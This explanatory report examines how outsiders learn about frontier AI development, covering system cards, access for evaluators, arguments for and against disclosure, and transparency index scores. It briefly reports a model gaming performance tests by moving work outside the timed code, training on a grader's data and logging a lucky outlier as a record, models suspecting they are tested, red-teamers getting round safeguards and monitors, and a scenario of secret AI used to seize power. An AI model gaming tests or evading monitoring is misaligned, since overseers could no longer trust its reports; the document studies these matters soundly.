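# Making frontier AI development visible to outsiders: disclosure, audits, access and public influence

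## What do AI companies know that outsiders do not?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The company that trains a frontier model is its developer, and an outsider is anyone the developer does not employ, such as a regulator, outside evaluator, researcher, journalist or member of the public. The developer gathers the data, pays for the computers, runs most of the tests and uses the model first, so it learns nearly everything about the model before outsiders do.

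Developers have accepted, at least in principle, that they should share some of this information. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) starts from a promise sixteen companies made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to be publicly transparent about how they assess and manage their models' risks. The promise exempts information whose publication would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Details too sensitive for the public should still go to "trusted actors" such as home governments. The exemption leaves a good deal to the developer's judgement, and outsiders need some idea of what information a company holds to judge whether it is using the exemption fairly.

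### What a developer learns at each stage

By the time training starts, Belfield points out, a company already knows the planned dates, the amount of computation (measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP), the contents of the training data, the location and power supply of the computing cluster, the security measures, the capabilities it expects, and who will test the model and how many weeks they will have. Belfield was describing what companies could share. These items are most useful together because a reader can check one against another using "scaling laws", the regularities that link computation and data to performance. If a company forecasts a modest model from a gigantic training run, for example, someone can ask why. Belfield notes that a year before he wrote, governments first heard of a powerful new model from the company's own blog post.

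Training has two broad parts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a vast collection of it. In post-training, the developer uses further examples and feedback to turn the predictor into an assistant. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a convenient example because it has a long system card, a document that reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the composition of the training data in one sentence, as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. The same passage names Anthropic's web crawler and mentions its filtering methods, but does not give the amount of data or computation.

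Training also gives the developer more than one model. Anthropic keeps "snapshots" from different points in training, and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which its testers use to see what the model can do when it does not refuse. The biology experts who tested Mythos Preview for weapons risks used a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot, because their trials took too long to start only once the final model was ready. Based on automated tests, Anthropic was confident that the snapshot and the final model had about the same relevant capabilities.

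Companies learn from testing how their models fail as well as what they can do. In one automated test, which scored the model on how much it could speed up a program, Mythos Preview moved the work outside the section being timed. In another, it found the grader's test data and trained on them. Anthropic had seen neither trick before in these tests and excluded the affected results. It also published an episode in which the model, asked to make some code faster, ran about 160 extra experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, and logged a lucky outlier as a new record. Staff picked that episode and a few others from internal reports of problems, looking for cases that were representative and easy to share, and redacted some technical details. Outsiders can read only this selection, while staff can read all the reports.

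Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, often before or without public release. Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Anthropic wanted some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. Staff began using the model on 24 February, six weeks before Anthropic announced it.

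On at least one question, what they learned in those weeks mattered more than the test scores. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. The automated tests that once helped to rule this out could no longer do so for Mythos Preview. The company decided that the model was below the threshold, mainly because staff had used it every day and it did not seem close to replacing them. An outsider could therefore have every test score and still lack the main evidence for the decision. In a survey of eighteen people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. One official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, made the final judgement, and Anthropic conceded that the basis for it is hard to make clear to others.

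The developer does not know everything either. Anthropic wrote that it found oversights late in its evaluation that could have led it to underestimate the model, and that it was not confident it had found them all. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the two newer models that Anthropic released in November 2026 said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour outside the laboratory harder to predict. Outsiders with access might add to what the developer knows on questions like this.

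### The public model and the private one

Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview but did not release the model to the public. It said the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and gave this as its main reason for not offering the model generally. Instead, it gave access to the members of *Project Glasswing*, its scheme for securing critical software, which included eleven outside launch partners (Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them) and over 40 other organisations. According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's safety policy did not require this restriction. The programmer Simon Willison, who was not one of the partners, thought the restriction was a reasonable trade-off. Willison also quoted Anthropic's statement that it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available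 but hoped eventually to offer models of that class at scale.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the two are the same underlying model, but Mythos has the safeguards lifted in some areas. That month Anthropic also withdrew its Mythos-class models worldwide after a US export control order, according to iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*. They were available again by late November, when Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page listed versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Mythos and Fable as "active". The page lists Mythos Preview as "deprecated" since 9 June, meaning that it still runs but Anthropic no longer recommends it. Its retirement date is "To be announced".

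Anthropic now grants restricted access through a three-tier vetting scheme, which it set out in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Glasswing's members move into the least restricted tier, and Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member of that tier, as CNA explains in *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

The Fable and Mythos pairs make the gap between public and private models easy to see. Fable 5.2 has classifiers, programs that screen requests and block the risky ones. When someone asks Fable to attack a computer system, even as an authorised test, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Opus 5 answers most biology research requests. In early testing, Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and Help Net Security reports the company's claim that the safeguards are as robust as before. Subscribers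 may well notice that fewer requests are blocked, but they can't check the robustness claim because they have no way to count the dangerous requests that now get through.

Even for a single public model, the documentation can fall behind as the model changes. *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls this "documentation drift" and gives the example of a 2024 update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic published much better benchmark results without explaining what had produced them, and programmers began calling the updated model "Claude 3.6" to distinguish it from the old one.

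### Who finds out

Developers may share information with only a few outsiders, and governments can receive details that nobody else does. In Belfield's example, a company might assure the public that its security against theft is sufficient, but tell only its home government which of the five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation, it has reached. Government bodies were among the outside testers of Mythos Preview. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but Hatheway (2026) stresses in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that these are voluntary. CAISI is a testing body, and what its staff learn may not reach a regulator with the power to enforce rules.

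A small group of outside evaluators has more access than other outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic give METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do, access to models before release, and METR gets computing credits from the developers it works with. Hatheway writes that groups without such a relationship often cannot get full access to models and training data. Some evaluators may even work inside the company, while most academic researchers can use only the public product. Anthropic lists as a drawback of retiring old models that researchers can no longer use them for ongoing and comparative studies.

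Journalists depend heavily on the developer's own account, and the first version of that account can be wrong. The day after it published the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic removed a quotation attributed to the model because an older model had produced it. It also corrected its summary of findings by Eleos AI Research, an independent evaluator, to match the latest version of the group's report. A reporter who relied on the card on the first day would have passed both mistakes on to the public.

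Members of the public can see the press coverage and published documents, and can use the public model. They can read that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own benchmark, but they cannot easily repeat the test because the safeguards on the company's generally available models block most security work.

### From disclosure to influence

Outsiders can learn what a developer knows through disclosure or access. Disclosure is information that a developer releases, by choice or by legal duty. Examples include system cards and risk reports (periodic written assessments of the risks from a developer's models and practices as a whole). The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose. Access is permission or ability to examine a model or records, or to question staff, directly instead of reading the developer's account.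 METR, for example, has access when it runs its own tests on an unreleased model. The developer chooses which questions its disclosures answer, while an outsider with access can ask questions the developer had not thought of or had hoped to avoid.

The term "observability", as used here, has its roots in the study of online platforms. *Towards platform observability* (Rieder and Hofmann, 2020), which discusses companies such as YouTube, Uber and Airbnb, distinguishes it from transparency. Other scholars had already often used the two words as synonyms. In the paper's account, transparency nominally describes a state that may exist or not, while observability draws attention to the conditions under which somebody can actually observe, such as the data they can get, how long they can keep looking, and whether they have the skills and money to make sense of it.

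"Towards platform observability" makes two criticisms of transparency. The first, which draws on earlier work by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, is that transparency relies on a chain of assumptions: disclosure leads to visibility, visibility to insight, and insight to sound regulatory judgement. Each step can fail. Someone always chooses what to show, and organisations change their behaviour when they know that others are watching, sometimes by producing tidy official reports while informal practices continue. The second criticism is that the systems themselves are hard to inspect. In a spam filter that has learned from users' labels, every word in a message contributes to the verdict, so an inspector who opens the filter finds no single rule to read. YouTube's recommendations come from two models, one that picks a few hundred candidate videos and another that ranks them, and the whole system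 keeps changing. An audit, meaning an outsider's check against stated criteria, can be out of date soon after it ends.

Rieder and Hofmann therefore asked for a wider view of what is at stake, with the public interest as the standard; observation that continues over time; and support for many kinds of observer, including journalists and civil society groups as well as regulators. They liked the example of a German government unit that requires petrol stations to report their prices in real time, so that anyone can build an app on the data. They also wanted observation to have legal backing, because a company can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it likes. They noted that Facebook had just sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform. A later article, *Outside the Black Box*, presents their idea as a pragmatic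 alternative to treating transparency as a matter of algorithms alone.

Applied to frontier AI, observability is how well outsiders can find out, on a continuing basis, what is happening inside a developer, through disclosure and access together. The concept fits AI imperfectly. Users can see much of what a platform does, and Rieder and Hofmann could point to volunteers who recorded their own search results with a browser plug-in. Volunteers can't do this for a model in internal deployment, because it has no outside users. But their point about time applies more strongly to AI. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in seven months, and a careful study of Mythos Preview would now describe a model that the company no longer recommends.

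Being able to observe a developer does not give someone a say in what it does. Participation means taking part in a process that is supposed to inform or make a decision, for instance by answering a consultation or testifying at a hearing. Influence means changing the decision. People often participate without influence, as when a company listens to them and then carries on as planned. The surest way to have influence is to hold a decision right, which is a recognised power to approve, block or change an action, for example through a vote, a permit or a court order.

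These ideas form a longer chain than the one Rieder and Hofmann criticised. Hidden information becomes visible when the developer discloses it or an outsider gets access. Someone with enough skill and context then has to understand it, which is hard when the deciding evidence is one officer's reading of six weeks of office experience. Next, someone has to act on it, by complaining, suing, legislating or refusing to buy. The information is decisive only if the decision changes as a result. The chain can break at any point, and it can also bypass the public, since a government may act on a private briefing. With the export control order of June 2026, the government exercised a decision right, and the models came off the market. The disclosures of April had made public what such models could do, but the order alone is not evidence that officials would have decided otherwise without them.

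## Why should the public know what AI can do, and what should stay secret?

The companies themselves accept that outsiders should know something about frontier models. People disagree about how much, who should be told and how soon, and the answer depends partly on what the information is for. A school planning next year's exams needs a rough idea of what the next models will do, and a scientist checking a company's safety claims needs test methods and records, but neither needs instructions for making a pathogen.

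### What outsiders could do with the information

One reason to tell the public about new AI capabilities is that some of the outsiders they affect could prepare if they heard early enough. Belfield's examples are schools, universities, job centres, retraining services, police forces and national cyber agencies. At present they hear late. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed that three to nine months typically pass between a capability first existing and the company announcing it. Some preparation doesn't require publicity. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* calls on companies to tell biosecurity experts and officials immediately if a model can explain new routes to biological weapons, which companies could do privately. But there are too many schools to brief in confidence,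 so preparing them requires public disclosure.

Outside experts may also catch mistakes that a company's staff miss. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States found ways around safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies used the findings to strengthen those safeguards. In each case a company let a few specialists examine something the public could not see, so the examples support expert access more strongly than publication.

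Kokotajlo wants many more people to examine a company's safety case, its written argument that a system is safe enough. He thinks openness would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower onto it. He recalls that some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, and that they did a lot of calculations before concluding it was safe. He expects AI projects to face equally serious questions with fewer calculations and more speculation, and he does not want a few dozen people to settle them. His multiplier is a guess, and the extra reviewers would help only if someone at the company read their comments.

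Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball make the argument from democracy in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024). The companies say that society should set AI policy by democratic deliberation. Ball and Kokotajlo answer that people can't deliberate about something when they have no idea what it is. A misinformed public might pass "clueless laws", or pass none when it needed some. Their argument assumes that legislators would use better information if they had it. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models (large general-purpose models). They blame a lack of information, though officials may equally have failed to use what companies had already published.

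Workers could use the information to bargain. A union negotiating a three-year contract would want to know which tasks employers will soon be able to automate, and a forecast before the talks would be more useful than a detailed system card afterwards. Ball and Kokotajlo do not make this argument, which also assumes that the workers have something to bargain with. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), an article on automated decisions about people, offers some support for a narrower version. The article treats it as socially desirable for people to use information about an algorithm to qualify for a favourable decision or avoid an unjustified bad one.

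Kokotajlo also fears that secret AI would concentrate power. He predicts that the first company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, will hide it while using it to build something stronger. The company's leaders and a few people in the White House would then make all the important decisions, and they could use the system to take over the government or to avoid trial for reckless choices they had already made. He says he is not confident in this forecast, but he supports it with a good historical example. The leaders of the Manhattan Project hid it from Congress partly because they feared that Congress would cut off the money. Secrecy mattered there because Congress had the power to stop the project, so telling people without such power would do less.

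### From four measures to total transparency

Ball and Kokotajlo had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. In October 2024, a few weeks after the governor vetoed it, they proposed measures that both could support. Under their proposal, when a developer first observed a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan, the public would learn that the capability existed but not how the company had achieved it. The government's AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company.

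Developers would also publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow. Users could then tell whether a model's behaviour was intended, and more people could spot problems in the principles. Ball and Kokotajlo thought people also had a democratic right to know what principles such powerful systems were being trained to follow. Companies would publish their safety cases, with redactions, so that scientists and the public could criticise them, but would not need a regulator's approval. Employees who reported lawbreaking or extreme risks would get roughly the protection that SB 1047 had offered, so that someone could speak up when a company broke its commitments.

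Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed legal duties for only the largest developers. It suggested possible cut-offs of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. Each company would publish a framework for assessing and reducing severe risks, certify that it was following the framework, and publish a system card when it deployed a model. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would apply. Anthropic opposed more detailed rules because testing methods go out of date within months. It wanted a law partly because companies could otherwise withdraw their disclosures as models became more powerful. Anthropic said the leading companies already did something similar, so the plan would have required little new from them. California's SB 53 has since made some of these duties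 law.

The two proposals differ most in timing. Anthropic ties the system card to deployment. If that means release to customers, a company could use a model internally for months without publishing a system card. Ball and Kokotajlo's disclosure would come when the company first noticed the capability, which would give people more time to prepare.

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's nonprofit, went much further in July 2026 with a scenario called AI 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that it recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. The plan depends on a deal that lets the United States and China each check how the other is using its computing power. It sets out several levels of openness, and the project prefers the one it calls "total research transparency".

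Under total research transparency, anyone could see nearly all frontier research, including algorithms, code and experiment records. Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and some of the data would stay inside the data centres, where no human could look at them directly. The centres would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second, so that the weights, which are very large files, would be hard to smuggle out. Bidders would compete for that bandwidth in an auction, and a free public database would keep a copy of everything that left. Members of the public could also buy computing time inside the centres and run experiments on half-trained models, as company researchers do.

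The alternative, "filtered transparency", puts the researchers behind a physical security boundary with American and Chinese auditors. The auditors see enough to check that everyone is keeping the deal, and the public gets reports that both sides have approved and may have redacted. Customers can still use the finished models. Some ideas would still leak because researchers go home from time to time. The project very roughly guesses that 47% of algorithmic progress would leak under this design, compared with 67% under total transparency. It still prefers total transparency because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects elsewhere. If only insiders can see the research, officials have to rely on advice from employees of the companies they are regulating.

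Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a blog post by an evaluator at METR, shows what evaluators can miss when disclosure is limited. When METR assessed several companies in 2026, it had to show in advance how each question bore on the risk that a model might pursue goals its makers did not intend, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the evaluator compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked. Once METR could discuss its findings with more people, they raised considerations the small team had missed. Even so, the evaluator calls total transparency "a very tall order", since it would destroy immensely valuable company secrets and give away much of the American lead over China. The evaluator expects to have to settle for something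 based on audits.

### The case for secrecy

Some information is dangerous to share. A test showing that a model can help make a weapon may also reveal how to get that help. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (2025), on exchanges between government AI safety institutes, warns that such methods could aid misuse of present or future models, and that each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Charnock and colleagues similarly worry that a published description of the systems that monitor a company's models for bad behaviour could help an attacker, or a misbehaving model, evade that monitoring.

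Computer security offers a partial reply, because publishing a flaw often gets it fixed. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) reviews earlier work on when this holds. Publishing is more likely to help if attackers probably know the secret already, and if defenders can use openness to find and repair weaknesses. Armies keep maps of their minefields secret, since outsiders could teach them little about where the mines are. By this standard, it makes sense to publish a software flaw after it is repaired, but not a way to make a pathogen more dangerous, because the human body can't be patched like software. Ball and Kokotajlo's rule, to disclose the capability and keep the method private, deals with most of the problem. Malicious people can still learn from the disclosure which model is worth trying to steal, and Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things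 sooner.

Theft is a more general worry. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in every game. Publishing material that spies are trying so hard to get looks foolish. Kokotajlo replies that the Chinese government will find out in any case, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. That answers only part of the worry, because criminal groups and smaller AI companies don't have a government's spies. One reader who commented on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the announcement of the scenario, objected that people could use newly published techniques to make existing open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) dangerously capable. Another pointed out that nobody can take the information back if the policy proves to be a mistake. These objections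 apply most strongly to total transparency, and much less to publishing test results or a safety case.

Companies also have ordinary trade secrets. Belfield notes that advance notice of a training run could tell rivals about release dates, likely performance, and costs. A company that has paid for an unusual dataset loses some of its advantage if competitors hear of it. Belfield would weigh these harms against the benefit to society item by item. Charnock and colleagues suggest less harmful ways to tell the public something useful, such as publishing a summary of how a company divides its computing power instead of exact figures, or waiting a short time before revealing which models belong to the same family.

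Companies can also use commercial secrecy to hide things they would prefer not to defend. Belfield mentions the allegation that more openness about training data would reveal copyrighted material and help people sue. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* argues more generally that trade secrecy claims can shield conduct that harms the public interest, though it accepts that disclosure can also harm society. Someone outside the company therefore needs to be able to check such claims, at least in private.

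### Would openness speed up the race?

A company that sees a rival pull ahead may speed up its own work. Charnock and colleagues worry, for example, that competitors would shift computing power towards automated research if they learned that a rival had done so on a large scale. Kokotajlo once opposed openness for this reason, but changed his mind because he came to believe rivals were already racing about as hard as they could.

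Formal models suggest that the effect of revealing capabilities depends on how close the rivals are. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* models states competing to deploy a dangerous military technology. Revealing their capabilities can make the race less dangerous if they turn out to be far apart, and more dangerous if they turn out to be close.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. Each firm chooses a speed between zero (a pause) and one (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, advances at a fixed speed between the two. There is no risk until the more advanced firm's capability passes the threshold. After that, there is a chance of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and this chance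 does not fall, and may rise, as the gap widens. Each firm earns more as it progresses and less as its rival does. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is not an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better by slowing down, and the firms can keep within the safety threshold. If the risk is in between, either outcome can last.

Fudenberg and Koh then hide each firm's newest capabilities from the other until a fixed time has passed. This makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival sees it and responds. This is a good argument for openness about internal models, but only the rival needs to know about the capability, so a trusted inspector could inform the rival without telling the public. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that an internal capability creates no risk until the firm deploys it, which leaves out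 the dangers of internal deployment. And if the firms think the risk is low, they will race whether or not they can see each other's newest capabilities.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing, in turn, is likely to encourage secrecy and so make public debate harder. If so, anyone who waits for the race to calm down before asking for openness could wait a long time.

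### Would companies stop looking for problems?

A company that must publish any dangers it finds may choose not to look hard for them. Kolt and colleagues list this among the obstacles to their own reporting scheme, and the AI Futures Project admits that total transparency could discourage research that makes companies look bad, such as tests of misbehaviour. A law that covers only test results cannot solve this, because it doesn't require companies to run the tests.

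Companies have the same incentive even when they have no duty to publish. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), companies have sometimes lost court cases after discussing dangers in internal documents that the other side could obtain, which gives them a reason to write as little as possible. The paper proposes requiring companies to keep this documentation and having outsiders examine it. A company could then no longer protect itself by keeping no records, but it could still choose easy tests, so someone would have to check the tests too.

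Kolt and colleagues would add legal protection for companies that report, and penalties for those that misreport negligently or deliberately. They would also remove the company's name from some reports shared with other developers and experts, but governments would still get the name. The drawback is that customers who learn of a serious accident at an unnamed company can't tell which company to stop using.

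### Who learns what, and when

Most of these replies rely on tiered disclosure, giving different people different amounts of detail, which has wide support among researchers. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that progress in measuring AI risks would depend partly on tiered disclosure. The proposals differ on who should be in each tier.

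| Proposed by | Information | Who would receive it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Training dates, expected computation and capability | The public if the benefit outweighs the cost, otherwise trusted actors such as the home government | Before training |
| Ball and Kokotajlo | The fact that a major new capability exists | The public | When the developer first observes it |
| Kolt and colleagues | Training methods, data and computation | Governments only | Left open |
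| Kolt and colleagues | Test results, incidents and safeguards | Governments, participating developers and independent experts | Left open |
| Charnock and colleagues | Use and oversight of internal models | Summaries for the public, details for regulators and trusted evaluators | After a significant change, or every 90 days |

The lines between tiers are hard to draw. Kolt and colleagues admit that a technique for making a model behave well may also help make it capable, so it could belong in either of their rows. Charnock and colleagues let companies choose between public and private disclosure for now. They expect companies to have little incentive to mislead, because written claims leave a record, but they accept that outsiders can't easily verify a report without access to the models.

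The paper on AI safety institutes warns that if an institute shares a company's secrets too widely, the company may stop providing them unless the law requires it to. That gives officials a reason to keep the trusted group small, which makes it less likely that someone will notice what the others have missed.

Tiered disclosure can also leave the public with very little information. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers evaluators who work inside companies and describes an option in which the public learns only that an independent review took place. Companies may agree to this more readily, and it is better than a review nobody hears about, but a parent or a union official would learn almost nothing about what the model can do. Tiered disclosure works for finding errors, which mainly requires good experts with enough access, but deliberation and bargaining require much more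 of the information to be public.

### From knowing to taking part

Kokotajlo expects openness to bring a "much more representative range of voices" into the discussion, although he concedes that "the same tiny group of biased people" would still make the decisions. The voices may not be representative, however. Researchers have tested whether public information produces accountability in other fields, but the claim that it would do so in frontier AI still rests mostly on argument.

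People need to be able to understand what companies disclose. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who studied the biological test results OpenAI published for o1-preview. The analyst could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of "high risk", and was not sure that OpenAI could tell either. If a specialist can't interpret the results, most citizens probably can't either. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that a standard rating could help readers compare companies, if the assessments were similar enough. Kolt and colleagues want the government officials who receive reports to have technical competence, secure systems, legal authority and independence, and warn that building this up will take time and talent.

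Following AI closely also takes more time than most people have. METR's professional evaluators needed months for their assessment. An organisation can do the reading once for thousands of members, so a nurse whose union employs a technical adviser is much better placed than a freelance translator without one. Even if research were totally transparent and everyone could read the results, people with money would have an advantage because they could buy computing time and bid for bandwidth. The METR evaluator expects researchers at competing companies to be especially useful critics, because they have the most relevant expertise and the best incentives. Transparency would probably lead more people to take part, but many of them would be academics, rival companies and well-funded campaign groups.

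Outsiders also need a way to act on what they learn. Under Ball and Kokotajlo's plan, a reader who finds a flaw in a company's safety case can publish a criticism, but the company can ignore it because no regulator has to approve the safety case. Anthropic hopes that disclosure will give policymakers the evidence to decide whether further regulation is needed, which leaves any further action to them. AI 2040 has a similar gap between countries. In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a co-author of the scenario told a critic that the team had debated how much structure to impose and had chosen to let nations handle problems case by case. Under the plan, people in both countries could read nearly all the research, but to stop a project they would still have to persuade a government, and the plan does not say how they could bring their concerns to one.

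## How much do AI companies publish?

Most of what outsiders know about frontier models comes from documents that developers publish, usually by choice, although some laws now require them. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have tried to measure how much companies disclose. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each company out of 100. Few other measures of AI companies, rather than their models, go back several years.

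### How a company earns a point

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) consists of 100 questions, called indicators, each worth one point and divided into three groups. Thirty-four are about what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and money. Thirty are about the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the company released it. The other 36 are about what happens afterwards, including who uses the model, what the company forbids and how it deals with incidents. Each indicator has an invented example of a good answer and notes on what earns the point.

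For the 2025 edition, the team contacted 23 companies and asked them to answer every question about their flagship model. Seven did: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. The team thought six of the companies that had not sent reports, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, were too important to leave out, so it wrote their reports itself from websites, technical papers and other public documents.

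The team also had an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 do the search for those six companies. For each company, the agent missed information the researchers had found on an average of 8 indicators, but found information they had overlooked on an average of 13. Experts still had to check its results, because some of what it found looked relevant but wasn't. If specialists searching for published information miss this much of it, an ordinary customer will probably miss more.

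Two members of the team then scored each answer separately. They agreed 89% of the time and settled the other cases by discussion. Companies saw their provisional scores and could clarify or add to their answers, after which the average score rose by almost ten points. Responding to the scorers can therefore noticeably improve a company's score.

The first indicator covers how the developer acquires the data used to build its model. The notes list the possible methods: using existing public datasets, crawling the web, taking data from the company's own products, licensing it from others, having people create it, generating it with AI models, or something else. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, contains OpenAI's answer, which came from the system card for its o3 and o4-mini models. OpenAI wrote that the data included public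 information from the internet, information it accessed through partnerships, and information that users, trainers and researchers "provide or generate".

OpenAI scored zero because the scorers thought its answer left the exact methods unclear. For example, a partnership might or might not involve a paid licence, and it is unclear whether AI models generated any of the data. In the example of a good answer, which is only two sentences long, an imaginary company says that it crawls the internet, licenses data and generates more with models, but uses no new human-made data and no data from its own products. It gives no suppliers or quantities, so a real company could say as much without giving away many secrets.

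The third indicator requires a company to name its web crawler and explain how to opt out. OpenAI earned the point by naming GPTBot and explaining that website owners can block it with a robots.txt file, which lists the pages crawlers should avoid, or by blocking its published internet addresses. This was OpenAI's only point on the first 28 indicators, and it gave no answer to 23 of them.

### Scores since 2023

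| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score | Where the evidence came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents found by the team |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports by the companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 | Seven reports by companies, six by the team |

IBM scored 95 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the highest score in the Index's history. xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored lowest, with 14 each. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while OpenAI lost 14 points and Anthropic 5. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI came first and second in 2023 but were the bottom two in 2025.

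IBM answered nearly all the questions and has stayed in business, but it isn't a very good guide to what a frontier developer would give up by doing the same. It estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million. Wan and colleagues note that the companies whose models probably used the most computation were also the most secretive about how much they used. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle of the ranking, and the team suspects that they want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from an excellent one.

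The 2025 average isn't directly comparable with the much higher earlier one because the team changed the test. Of the 100 indicators, 9 stayed the same, 55 were new, and 36 came from rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. The team also raised the standard. For example, a company could previously earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but it now has to list the capabilities it deliberately improved in post-training.

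The set of companies scored also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new in 2025 and scored between 14 and 32. Without them, the average would have been about 49 instead of 40. A change of method also explains much of the earlier rise to 58. In 2023 the researchers used only the information they could find. In 2024 they asked companies to write reports, and companies made new information public on an average of about 17 indicators each.

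Even so, some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%, and Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped. However, the drop of 17 or 18 points in the average score, to 40.69 in 2025, does not measure how much less open companies became.

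A 2026 edition does not seem to have appeared. Stanford's AI Index, a broader annual survey, repeated the 2025 figures in its own 2026 edition, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported the same scores as news. The scores describe the flagship models of May 2025, such as Claude 4 and Grok 3, which their makers have since replaced.

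### What companies keep to themselves

Companies disclosed least about training data. They earned 15% of the available points for its basic properties, such as size and language, and 31% for explaining how they acquired it. They also disclosed little about how people use their models (25%) and about computation (26%). Ten of the 13 disclosed none of the main facts about the environmental impact of building their models. By contrast, the companies earned 69% of the points for their acceptable use policies, and all of them published their terms of use, which can help a company in court.

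Copyright lawsuits and competition discourage companies from being open about their data and computing power. Good results on capability tests help sell the product, so 12 of the 13 companies published some results. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that would let others repeat the tests. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell how many of the answers a model had already seen.

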